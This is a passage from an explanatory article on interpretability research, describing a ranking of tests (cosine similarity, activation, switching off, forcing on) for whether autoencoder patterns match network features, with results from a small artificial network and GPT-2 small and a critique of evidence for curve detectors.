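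The inactive patterns arose because the artificial network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. The autoencoder learned one pattern for each line, and its patterns can only have positive activations, so the pattern became active for one feature of the pair and never for the other. The cosine test ignores sign, so it gave both features almost perfect scores.

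Bal's ranking, from the weakest test to the strongest, is as follows.

| Test | What a pass shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The pattern points in the right direction | Whether it is ever active when the feature is present |
| Activation | The pattern is active when the feature is present | Whether it is also active for other things |
| Switching the pattern off | This removes the feature from the output and changes little else | Whether forcing the pattern on would produce the feature |
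| Forcing the pattern on | This adds the feature to the output | Whether the pattern is active when the feature occurs naturally |

The order is slightly misleading, because a feature can pass the last test and fail the two before it, as all five inactive patterns did. Switching them off had no effect, since they were already inactive, but forcing them on in the right direction changed the intended feature at least 143 times as much as the others. Someone could use such a pattern to change the network's output but not to monitor the network, so which test matters most depends on the purpose of the explanation.

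Bal warns that the rates from such a small network may not apply to real ones. In a trial with a looser threshold of 0.5 on the language model GPT-2 small, seven of 83 concepts passed, and one of those had a pattern that was never active. With only seven passes, the true share of passing concepts whose pattern is never active could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 58 percent.

By this ranking, the evidence for the curve detectors has a gap, because none of the seven arguments involves switching the detectors off and measuring what the network can no longer do. The synthetic curves show that the units are active when a curve is present, the other drawings and photographs show that they are fairly selective, and the weights show that later units receive their output. These results leave open how much the network's recognition of a clock, for example, depends on the curve detectors.
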